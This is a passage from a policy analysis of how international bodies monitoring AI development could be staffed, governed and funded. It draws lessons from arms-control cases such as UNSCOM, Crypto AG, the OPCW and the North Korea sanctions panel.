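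Higher pay for inspectors would be expensive for an arms control agency but small compared with spending on AI. A hundred inspectors paid $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, more than the OPCW's whole budget of $91 million. But the 100,000 chips in the Greywater data center would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each, so a year's salaries would come to about 3% of that.

Member states would also have to pay reliably. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). AI inspectors with offers from industry would probably leave rather than wait for governments to settle such a dispute. The founders could reduce this risk by collecting several years of salary funding from member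 states in advance.

A strict limit on service also means that every inspector will eventually need another job. In the last year of a term, an inspector might go easy on a company that might later hire them. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets, and these could also discourage such favors. If inspectors served for five years and then received full pay for a year away from the industry, payroll costs would rise by about 20%. Some secrets might lose their value in that year, but the inspector's skills would also become dated.

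*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise, so it prefers private auditors under public supervision. Private firms could offer better salaries and longer careers. But if AI companies chose and paid these firms, the firms would face the same temptation as the auditors in Gujarat.

### Friendly years at the top

When leadership rotates on a fixed schedule, a state that wants to cheat can predict when a friendly head will be in charge. At ABACC, an Argentine and a Brazilian alternate as secretary general, each serving a year. This is fairly safe for nuclear inspections because a secret weapons program usually takes several years, so a cheating state would have to hide it from the other country's secretary general. An AI project could wait for a friendly head and finish before that head's term ended. Greywater could complete its 23-day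 forbidden run 15 times in one year. An agreement with alternating heads would therefore need a deputy from the rival state who could order inspections without the head's approval.

The length of the term matters less if the head can seek another one. The OPCW's director-general serves a renewable four-year term, according to Swissinfo's *Diplomática suiza Sabrina Dallafior sustituirá al español Fernando Arias* (2025). A director-general who hopes for reappointment has a reason not to offend influential governments. A single, longer term would remove that reason and give the agency more continuity, but a poorly chosen head would stay in office longer.

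### Elections and lotteries among states

Rotating the states on a council can exclude a great power. The OPCW's member states elect the 41 members of its Executive Council for two-year terms. Russia lost its seat in 2023, when it fell one vote short, and has not regained it. On November 24, 2026, Poland and Estonia won the two eastern European seats with 117 and 111 votes, while Russia received 46, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). Neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept that risk in an AI agreement. Both would probably demand permanent seats, leaving only the other seats to rotate.

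A lottery would avoid election campaigns but could easily produce a lopsided council. Suppose seven seats are filled by lot from 30 eligible states, of which 12 are American allies, 12 are Chinese allies and six are neutral. Each bloc has a 27% chance of winning at least four seats, so one of them would hold a majority in 53% of terms. Drawing three members from each bloc and one neutral state would prevent this, but the neutral state would then hold the deciding vote and be the obvious target for vote-buying.

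Rotating the states that hold shares of the key to the monitoring archive also increases the number of former holders. With five holders and two-year terms, 25 states could have held a share within ten years. To shut out former holders, the archive would have to re-encrypt its files at each rotation.

### What a rotation schedule would have to settle

No published proposal for AI monitoring appears to set a schedule for rotating inspectors or key holders. Charnock et al. suggest a partial substitute, in which an embedded team's colleagues outside the AI company periodically review the team's findings. This would bring in fresh judgment without losing the team's experience, though both groups would still work for an organization that depends on the company for access. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that human regulators often rotate staff,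 but applies the idea to AI systems that oversee other AI systems.

At Greywater, six resident inspectors could serve staggered three-year terms, with one replaced every six months. If a newcomer needed six months to learn the site, five experienced inspectors would always be there to help. The schedule would have to specify who draws the replacement, how many names each state may reject, and how long an inspector must wait before returning to the site or joining an AI company.

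A rotation system would also need a rule for unfinished investigations, because a host could otherwise stall until the most suspicious inspector had to leave. That inspector could stay on the case until it closed, while a newcomer took over the routine work. Each inspector should also stay until a replacement arrives. If inspectors had to leave on a fixed date, the host could empty the team one post at a time by refusing visas to replacements.

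## Were past monitoring bodies shared by rivals captured or blocked?

Past monitoring bodies have been both captured and blocked. American intelligence agencies reportedly used UN arms inspections in Iraq as cover for their own spying in the 1990s. Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to close two investigations, in 2017 and 2024, after they had reported on Russia or its ally Syria. The evidence of blocking is much stronger than the evidence of capture, because vetoes are public and spying is secret. None of these bodies monitored computers, but the founders of an AI agreement would face the same decisions about who collects information, who judges it and who can refuse.

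### American equipment in the UN's Iraq mission

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM's chairman could order an inspection without a vote. The commission's mandate had no expiry date, so no Council member could end it by vetoing a renewal. Iraq could stop inspectors at the gate, but it had accepted inspections as a condition of the ceasefire.

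UNSCOM was weakest in collecting information. According to Global Policy Forum, it had a tiny permanent staff and borrowed inspectors, surveillance equipment and aircraft from more than 40 countries. It had no way to check the experts it borrowed. More than 30 governments gave the UN teams intelligence, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported. Although control was formally divided among many countries, few could supply the best equipment, and UNSCOM depended heavily on the United States, whose U-2 spy planes photographed Iraqi sites for it.

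UNSCOM also eavesdropped on Iraq itself. According to Time, Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks to listen to the security units that were hiding weapons. Rolf Ekéus, then chairman, approved these missions in 1996. An article reposted by CASI says he told Council members in early 1997 that the results might also help someone track Saddam Hussein. The scanners soon became too risky to carry and produced more recordings than the team could easily handle. According to Ritter's account in The Village Voice's *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, the United States took over UNSCOM's intelligence work in 1998 and restricted it to staff with American security clearances.

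The Clinton administration acknowledged some eavesdropping but said it had worked with UNSCOM, and only to find hidden weapons. Gellman (1999) then reported in The Washington Post that, in a second operation, US agencies had placed agents and spying equipment in the UN teams for three years to listen to the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, in Arms Control Today, explains that American technicians hid antennas in equipment they installed and ran, and used them to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. Gellman relied on government employees and documents, but the White House and State Department declined to comment directly, so his report is well sourced but officially unconfirmed.

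A more serious allegation is that information gathered through UNSCOM helped Washington choose targets for the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998. Newspapers reported this the next month, citing sources in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, according to Arms Control Today. Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus, answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether UNSCOM had facilitated spying, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy. If Gellman was right that nobody had told UNSCOM about the antennas, Butler's denial could have been sincere.

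Iraq had stopped cooperating with the inspectors in the autumn of 1998, and they left just before the bombing, so the spying reports did not end the inspections. But the reports gave Iraq a respectable reason to keep the inspectors out. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees, and Iraq did not admit them until November 2002. Almost four years without inspections had made it easier for governments to believe that Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons, but American investigators found none when they searched the country after the 2003 invasion.

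If Gellman was right, the hidden antennas were a real example of the private feed that engineers could build into Greywater's sensors. A Russian technician allowed to take apart UNSCOM's equipment might have found them, but might also have warned Baghdad about what UNSCOM could hear.

### A Swiss company with hidden owners

Crypto AG was a manufacturer rather than a monitoring body, but it is relevant because many AI proposals would have a neutral third party supply equipment, hold data or break ties. Governments bought Crypto's cipher machines partly because the company was Swiss. In about 1970, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. Crypto then sold some secure machines and others that the agencies had weakened so that they could read the messages. Swissinfo reports that the agencies spied on more than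 100 countries and read hundreds of thousands of messages between governments, embassies and military commands. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the operation continued until 2018.

This capture is established. Journalists revealed it in February 2020, and a Swiss parliamentary committee investigated for nine months, according to Swissinfo. The committee found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the owners since 1993. The service used this knowledge to decrypt foreign communications and did not inform the responsible minister, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the committee's summary. The officials in the neutral country who discovered the capture had more to gain from using it than from exposing it.

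Customers had some warning. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. After his release, his story reached the press and several governments suspended their contracts, but Iran kept buying. The Soviet Union and China, the CIA's main targets, had never been customers because they trusted only their own encryption machines. Swiss neutrality therefore mostly reassured countries that could not build or fully examine such machines themselves.

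In an AI agreement, the United States and China would probably be just as suspicious of a neutral supplier, and smaller members might have to trust it without being able to check its claims. A captured third party would be most dangerous under a 2-of-3 rule, because it could give the verifier the second vote it needed.

### What Iran accused the IAEA of in 2025

The IAEA's inspectors collect information about Iran's nuclear program, and its 35-member Board of Governors votes on whether a country has broken its obligations. No government has a veto on the board, but Iran controls access to its own sites. On June 12, 2025, the board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, bombing nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists, and the United States bombed three sites on June 22.

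Iranian officials accused the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the ground for the attack on Iran. Iranian media also claimed that the agency had passed the names of scientists to Israel. Iran published no proof that outsiders could check, and Grossi denied that an IAEA report had caused the war. An Iranian law suspending cooperation with the agency took effect on July 2, and its last inspectors left two days later. A few weeks before the war, the agency had itself accused Iran of obtaining confidential IAEA documents.

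Because of the breakdown, the agency could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran renounced the deal after European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions. By November, inspectors had still not seen the bombed enrichment plants.

None of this shows that anyone captured the IAEA. How much damage the accusation did is also unclear, because Iran's nuclear sites had just been bombed and its government had other reasons to keep foreigners away, including hiding what had survived. But the accusation gave Iran's parliament a justification, and it was almost impossible to disprove, because the IAEA would have had to show that no inspector, and no government that reads its confidential reports, had told Israel anything. A monitoring body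 with an exact record of what left each site could answer at least part of such a charge, which is another argument for the filters Daley wants.

### Three administrators who had to agree

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in Geneva in 1958. By 1960 they had broadly agreed that a single administrator would run an international network of monitoring stations and inspectors. On March 21, 1961, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, withdrew his government's agreement. He demanded a council of three administrators instead, one from the West, one from the Soviet bloc and one from a neutral country. The council could act only when all three agreed.

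Moscow's stated reason was fear of capture. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had sided with the West during the Congo crisis, and had already proposed replacing him, too, with three people. Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. American negotiators replied that the council would let the Soviet Union veto the monitoring of its own compliance. They would accept equal numbers of seats for the two blocs on a supervisory commission, but wanted a single administrator under it.

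Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to settle the matter when they met in Vienna in June. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on September 1. In November it dropped the three-member council but proposed a ban that each country would check with its own instruments, without international inspectors.

That last proposal suggests that the council was not the real obstacle. If Moscow had mainly feared a biased administrator, it would probably have kept asking for a different kind of administrator. It may have wanted to go on testing, or to keep foreigners out whoever was in charge. Still, UNSCOM's later history makes Khrushchev's fear look less absurd. The danger at UNSCOM came from staff and technicians working under an apparently neutral chairman, and having three chairmen with vetoes would not have removed it.

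### Who used chemical weapons in Syria?

The OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, sent a fact-finding mission to determine whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria's civil war, but the mission could not say who. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russian and American support, created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible. Its three leaders all signed its *Seventh report* (2017). They could publish findings without Russia's consent, but they needed the Council to keep renewing their mandate, and any of the five permanent members could veto a renewal.

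The mechanism blamed both sides in the war. According to a list published by SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments, it attributed two mustard agent attacks to a non-state actor, and three chlorine attacks and one sarin attack to the Syrian government. The sarin attack killed around 100 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Investigators considered eight explanations, including that someone had staged the attack to incriminate the government. They concluded that the government was responsible but said they were not certain which type of aircraft had dropped the bomb or where it had taken off, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017).

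Russia vetoed a renewal on October 24, two days before that report, but left open the possibility of reconsidering once it had seen the result. It then rejected the finding and vetoed an American draft on November 16, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it. A rival draft that Russia backed won only four of the nine votes it needed (Sanders-Zakre, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*). The next day, Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the work for just 30 days, and the mandate expired that night. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that Russia could accept an extension only if the Council corrected the mechanism's "fundamental flaws" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism*, 2017). Russia had one fair complaint: the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. But a 30-day extension would have given the Council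 time to discuss their methods, and the Japanese draft asked the Secretary-General for proposals on them.

Seven months later, other governments revived the work at the OPCW, where Russia had no veto. Member states met in The Hague in June 2018 and gave the organization the power to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). The vote was 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI. The 77% in favor was enough because the OPCW requires two-thirds of the votes cast and doesn't count abstentions.

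The new Investigation and Identification Team started in June 2019 with cases that the earlier investigators had not finished. Its mandate is to establish facts, but it cannot make a final finding that a country has violated the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to OPCW (2026). Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* says that by January 2026 the team had published five reports, which identified the perpetrators in seven cases.

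Russia's veto had delayed the findings, and Syria could still keep the new team out. France (2026) welcomed the fifth report as the first with which Syria had cooperated. By then, a new government had replaced President Bashar al-Assad, whom rebels had overthrown. In May 2026, OPCW experts found dozens of bombs and rockets that Assad's government had never declared. A different voting rule had been enough to produce findings about past attacks, but inspectors got access to the hidden weapons only after the government changed.

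### Fifteen years of the North Korea panel

The UN Security Council created a Panel of Experts in 2009 to report on violations of its sanctions against North Korea. The panel always included experts from the five permanent Council members, Japan and South Korea, according to Crisis Group. Any expert could block the panel from publishing a finding, any of the 15 Council members could block the sanctions committee from acting on a recommendation, and any permanent member could veto the renewal of the panel's mandate.

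A former coordinator of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea describes in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) how Russian and Chinese experts blocked some of its investigations from publication and weakened others. Governments then shared less intelligence with the panel because it could not use the best of it. The Security Council's sanctions committee had taken no concrete action since 2017 on any recommendation about implementing the sanctions. The vetoes made the panel less effective but not useless. It published 20 reports, and banks and insurers read them closely and cut off companies and ships that the panel had named.

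The United States also put pressure on the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea. Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the panel's finance expert from 2015 to 2019, recalls in 38 North's *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* (2024) that the United States tried to appoint someone who had represented the US government in the sanctions committee. China then replaced its expert with an official who answered to its foreign ministry, and other countries did the same. These governments were gradually capturing individual seats. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressuring the experts to alter a report, and then blocked the report's release itself (Euronews, 2018). Each side could therefore block a report that it thought the other had corrupted.

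Russia's interests changed in the autumn of 2023, when North Korea began shipping it ammunition for the war in Ukraine and the panel started to investigate. As the next vote on renewing the panel's mandate approached, Russia asked for all the sanctions to expire each year unless the Council renewed them. China wanted the sanctions committee to endorse the panel's reports before the Council received them, which would have given every committee member a veto over the reports. The United States offered a review of the sanctions and agreed to keep the panel's midterm report confidential, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024).

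On March 28, 2024, 13 Security Council members voted to renew the panel, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia called the panel biased and the sanctions outdated. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera "to avoid being caught red-handed". The sanctions remained legally binding, but the panel closed at the end of April.

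### What eleven like-minded states could replace

In October 2024 the United States and ten of its partners, including South Korea and Japan, formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work. The team published its first report 13 months after the panel closed.

The new team kept the power to publish and gained the freedom to write about Russia and China. MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) covered the trade that the panel had been investigating when Russia ended the panel. The team also kept a version of the panel's rule that the accused should have a chance to reply. It notified 35 countries before publishing *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), and included replies that offered substantial new information. The team's findings still have consequences.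 In October 2026, its members and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions over North Korean hacking and workers abroad, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

The team that now monitors North Korean sanctions without Russia and China lost the authority of the UN and the presence of skeptics. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) quotes the view that Russian and Chinese participation, "while often inconvenient, made the final consensus more powerful." The article predicts that neutral governments will be reluctant to help a Western team and describes multinational companies as a better audience, because they fear losing access to Western banks. The Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025) also predicts that the team will struggle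 for legitimacy. The team's members might also go easy on China to protect their trade, so leaving the rivals out doesn't guarantee independence.

The team's figures show why an outsider might want a skeptic among its members. One member state reported that North Korea had shipped as many as 9 million rounds of ammunition to Russia in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million over a longer period, though it counted fewer types of ammunition. Readers cannot inspect the intelligence behind the higher figure. The 2026 report puts the number of North Korean workers abroad at between 35,600 and 101,280, a range that at least shows the uncertainty. The report draws on information from governments and open sources, and the team says it could not independently verify everything it took from the media.

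Before the eleven governments set up their own team, the panel's former coordinator thought monitoring would work better outside the UN, with trained investigators chosen for their skill, while Kleine-Ahlbrandt, another former member, thought a body outside the UN would lack credibility and legal authority. The governments still want the old panel back, and in September 2026 they asked the Council to restore it "in the same strength and structure", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*. They evidently think the UN's authority is worth the vetoes that came with it, although they also risk little by asking while Russia can refuse.

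### Did the vetoes cause the failures?

These cases are famous for having gone wrong, so they cannot show how often shared monitoring fails. The INF inspections and ABACC also divided control between rivals, and both worked for years. Nobody has a complete list of such bodies from which to calculate a failure rate.

Rivalry could also make vetoes appear to cause breakdowns when they don't. In a hypothetical set of 20 monitoring bodies, ten are shared by hostile states and ten by friendly ones. Hostile states insist on a veto in eight of their ten bodies, and friendly states in two of theirs. With or without a veto, 60% of the bodies shared by hostile states collapse, compared with 10% of those shared by friendly states. On average, half of the bodies with vetoes would collapse, compared with a fifth of those without, even though the vetoes made no difference.

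Comparisons within a single case are more informative. Russia could have vetoed the North Korea panel at any renewal for 14 years, but the Council renewed it unanimously each time, so the veto did no harm until Russia had something to hide. Russia's veto then ended the panel, although 13 of the 15 members wanted it to continue. Syria offers an even better comparison, because many of the same governments voted on a similar question under two different rules. The investigation ended in the Security Council but was revived at the OPCW, so the voting rule itself mattered. The 1961 case is much weaker evidence about vetoes, because the Soviet Union was probably unwilling to accept inspectors under any rule.

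A North Korea panel run by the United States alone would not have needed Russia's vote, but it might have left out findings that embarrassed the West. Kleine-Ahlbrandt wrote a section for the UN panel on how sanctions were obstructing humanitarian aid, and almost every government except the United States praised it. She also reported that the payment network SWIFT was still serving North Korean banks that were under UN sanctions. This dismayed Western governments, but the publicity led SWIFT to cut the banks off.

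A single controller would also have been faster, but with a greater risk of error. Three days after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired cruise missiles at Syria's Shayrat air base after concluding on its own that the aircraft had come from there. Six months later, the joint investigators agreed that Syria's government was responsible but could not establish that the aircraft had taken off from Shayrat.

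Great powers have rarely been willing to put themselves under a single controller. In 1946 the United States proposed an international atomic authority whose penalties no government could veto, and the Soviet Union refused. Iraq accepted UNSCOM because it had lost a war. Most countries accept inspections by one agency, the IAEA, but the United States and China, as nuclear powers, choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. When rival great powers have not shared control, they have usually relied on separate national monitoring or on a coalition, like the MSMT, that the other side ignores.

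| Case | Who collected | Who decided | Who could block | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991–1999 | Inspectors and equipment on loan from governments | The chairman, under the Security Council | Iraq, by refusing entry | Washington admitted some eavesdropping; reports of spying behind UNSCOM's back are officially unconfirmed |
| Crypto AG, about 1970–2018 | The CIA and the BND, through weakened machines | The two agencies, as secret owners | Swiss officials who knew from 1993 but joined in | Proven capture of a supposedly neutral supplier |
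| IAEA in Iran, 2025 | IAEA inspectors | A board of 35 states, by vote | Iran, by refusing entry | Iran alleged collusion with Israel without public proof and suspended cooperation after the bombing |
| Test-ban control body, 1961 | Planned international stations and inspectors | One administrator in the Western plan, three in the Soviet plan | Each of the three administrators | The negotiators never created it |
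| Joint investigation in Syria, 2015–2017 | UN and OPCW investigators | A leadership panel of three | Any permanent Council member, at renewal | Russia ended it, and OPCW members revived the work without a veto |
| North Korea panel, 2009–2024 | Experts from rival states | All the experts, by consensus | Any expert, any sanctions committee member, or any permanent Council member at renewal | Governments weakened its reports and independence, then Russia ended it |
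| MSMT, since 2024 | Eleven American-aligned governments, including the United States | The same governments | Its members, but not Russia or China | It publishes freely but has less authority outside the West |

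## Which decision rules keep monitoring going when the parties disagree?

Monitoring is most likely to survive a dispute if it continues until the parties agree to stop it. A veto only prevents a decision, so its effect depends on what happens when no decision is made. Russia could close the Syria investigation and the North Korea panel by voting against their renewal. UNSCOM needed no renewal, and closing it took a new resolution, so any permanent member could have kept it open with a veto.

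The default also determines whether a guilty state benefits from delay. It does if an inspection must wait for approval, but if the inspection goes ahead while the parties argue, that state has to persuade others to stop it.

### Two treaties with opposite defaults

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop it, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes 31 votes, three-quarters of the council's 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain.

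By contrast, the test-ban treaty allows an inspection only if the council approves it. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the council has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote yes. Any 22 members can therefore block an inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away. According to the text published by the CTBTO, the organization preparing to run the treaty, the accuser and the accused can join the debate but not vote. If both have seats, 20 other members can block the inspection.

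During the test-ban negotiations, the United States wanted a "red light" procedure, in which inspections would go ahead unless the council stopped them. China wanted a "green light" procedure, in which the council would have to approve each inspection by a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. They settled on approval by 30 votes. The United States and China would probably have the same argument over an AI agreement.

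The difference could easily decide whether an inspection goes ahead. If the 49 eligible members of the test-ban council split as OPCW members did in their 2018 vote on Syria (82 to 24, with 26 abstentions), about 30 would vote for an inspection, exactly the number required. If one of them abstained instead, the inspection would not go ahead. On the chemical weapons council, the same split would produce about seven votes to stop an inspection, far short of the 31 needed.

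The test-ban treaty also changes its default as an inspection proceeds.

| Decision | What happens without enough votes | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Start a chemical weapons challenge inspection | It goes ahead | 31 of 41 |
| Start a test-ban inspection | It does not happen | 30 of 51 |
| Continue after the inspectors' first progress report | It continues | 26 of 51 |
| Drill for samples | No drilling | 26 of 51 |
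| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | It ends | 26 of 51 |
| Accept the inspectors' own advice to finish early | It ends | 34 of 51 |

Getting inspectors into the country is the hardest part. Once they are there, opponents need a majority to remove them, but drilling, the most intrusive step, needs fresh approval. AI inspections could follow a similar sequence, in which counting chips and checking cables would be easy to start but reading code would require a separate vote.

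### A right that nobody has used

A permissive rule does not help if nobody invokes it. The OPCW's director-general reported in *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. Governments have instead asked the OPCW for other missions, in countries including Syria, Malaysia and Ukraine.

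They have also used milder procedures. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom formally asked Russia for clarification under Article IX, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Russia replied eight days later, within the ten-day limit. In November, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop using riot-control gas in Ukraine and wanted the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Russia denies using illegal munitions.

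An accuser has good reasons to hesitate. It has to explain its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source, it looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, and it can expect retaliation. The unused right to demand an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that.

Disuse also causes practical problems. By May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 20 had not provided usable visa information. Delays at passport control could use up much of a 12-hour deadline without any government casting a vote.

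### Turning a veto around

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave individual governments a way around a Russian or Chinese veto. The Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but any government in the deal could complain that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. Under what diplomats called "snapback", the sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so one veto was enough to restore the sanctions.

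Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on August 28, 2025, less than two months before the right to do so was due to expire. On September 19, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the nine votes it needed. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. The procedure worked as designed, but Russia and China called it legally invalid and refused to recognize the result, and no voting rule could make them enforce the sanctions.

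The United States had made an earlier attempt to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. The other Council members could not outvote an American veto, so 13 of the 15 members objected that the United States was no longer a participant and had lost the right to use snapback. The Council's president took no action. An AI agreement with a similar rule would need to settle in advance who may trigger it, and whether a party that leaves loses that right.

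The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed its veto even more completely. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because every member had to consent to its adoption. Under the new rule, called reverse consensus, members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, oppose it. This made adoption practically automatic.

However, appointing appeal judges still required ordinary consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers. In December 2019 the appeal body fell below the three judges it needed to hear a case. A losing government could then file an appeal that nobody could hear, and the WTO could not adopt the ruling while the appeal was pending. The EU, China and several other members created a substitute appeal system in 2020, but the United States did not join.

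MIRI's draft treaty has a similar weakness, because the United States and China must agree on the head of its technical staff. If either refused every candidate, nobody could order urgent restrictions. The outgoing head could stay until a successor arrives, or the two governments could approve a list of candidates at the start and draw a name from it whenever they fail to agree.

### Paying for the inspectors

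A state that loses a vote on monitoring can still obstruct it by withholding money. In 2019 Russia and its allies tried to block the OPCW's 2020 budget because it funded the team that identifies who used chemical weapons. They lost by 106 votes to 19, according to Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje* (2019). The budget needed two-thirds of the votes, according to Sputnik's *La OPAQ aprueba presupuesto para 2020* (2019), so the opponents were far short of a blocking minority. Russia then withheld the part of its dues that would have paid for the team, and in 2023 its foreign ministry promised to keep doing so, as Sputnik's *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023) reports.

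Nineteen governments had failed to cut off the money by voting, but late payment by one large contributor, the United States, did much more damage to the organization in 2026. An outside expert told Reuters that the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October, The Times of Israel reports. The OPCW used up an €8 million reserve and told all its divisions to pause operational work from December 1, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

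The test-ban treaty takes away a member's vote once its unpaid dues reach two years' contributions. That is too slow for AI, and a great power might not mind losing its vote if it is trying to stop the organization's work. The founders of an AI monitoring body could instead set aside a year's running costs and have the previous year's budget repeat automatically when members cannot agree on a new one. A large contributor could still stop the work by refusing to pay until the reserve ran out.

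### Rules that expire on the chip

Aarne and Petrie apply these ideas to AI chips that enforce rules themselves. Such chips might accept new rules only if the United States, China and a group of smaller states acting as one had all signed them. This would protect each approver from rules aimed at its own industry. Every set of rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, so that owners could not keep running an old version. If no replacement arrived in time, the chips would lock.

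Suppose researchers discover a dangerous training method. Two approvers want to ban it, the third refuses, and the current rules expire in a week. Some of the approvers can extend the old rules to prevent a shutdown, and the number of signatures required determines who is under pressure.

If one signature is enough to extend the old rules, the approver that refused the ban can extend them alone, and the dangerous method stays legal. If an extension takes two signatures, the other two approvers can threaten to withhold theirs, which would lock every chip, unless the third accepts the ban. Aarne and Petrie point out that two approvers could use the same threat to extract unrelated concessions. If an extension takes all three signatures, any approver can make this threat alone.

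An approver could do the most harm if it had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips, because refusing to sign anything would then lock its rivals' chips while its own kept working.

A low threshold allows another kind of cheating. After all three approvers have signed a stricter set of rules, one could secretly extend the old set and use it in some of its own data centers. The chips there would have no record of the newer rules. Chips could prove to outsiders which version they were running, but an owner might claim that some chips had been lost in transit and use them at a hidden site. Aarne and Petrie also suggest signing devices that number every approval and cannot issue two that conflict, but leave the details to further research.

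If decisions required a supermajority instead of unanimity, the states could tighten the rules over one great power's objection. The great powers would probably still want a veto, but Aarne and Petrie think states might accept supermajority voting if they were unsure which of them would one day be outvoted.

Any of these outcomes would be less drastic if chips with expired rules fell back on a baseline of permitted uses instead of locking. An outvoted state would then mainly lose the ability to develop more advanced models. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept this loss indefinitely. They also expect such a baseline to be very hard to build into the first versions of the technology.

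One proposal for chips that need a license to operate favors the owner by default. A license from any one of several major states would be enough, so disabling an owner's chips would require all of those states to refuse. This would protect owners against a hostile government, but it would also let a reckless developer keep operating with a license from a single friendly state.

### Inspections that no government has to request

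Andersson Sundén and colleagues address the unused right of challenge inspection differently, by proposing that unusual patterns trigger inspections automatically, so no government would have to accuse a powerful neighbor. Their proposed organization would look for these patterns in power grids, chip exports, cloud service use, and data that companies volunteer. They leave open how sensitive the trigger should be.

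Setting the threshold for an inspection is difficult because compliant data centers also produce unusual readings. Suppose the network takes a weekly power reading from each of 500 sites, or 26,000 readings a year. If 1% of readings from compliant sites triggered an inspection, inspectors would make about 260 needless visits a year. Raising the threshold could cut that to 20, but inspectors would then miss more violations.

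Suppose a forbidden run like Greywater's raises a site's power use by three standard deviations, or three times the typical size of the site's normal fluctuations, and lasts long enough for three weekly readings. The results below assume that the fluctuations follow a bell curve and are independent from week to week.

| Trigger | Needless inspections a year | Chance of catching the run |
|---|---|---|
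| Power reading, low threshold | 260 | 98% |
| Power reading, high threshold | 20 | 82% |
| Power and network readings, both above the low threshold in the same week | About 3 | 92% |

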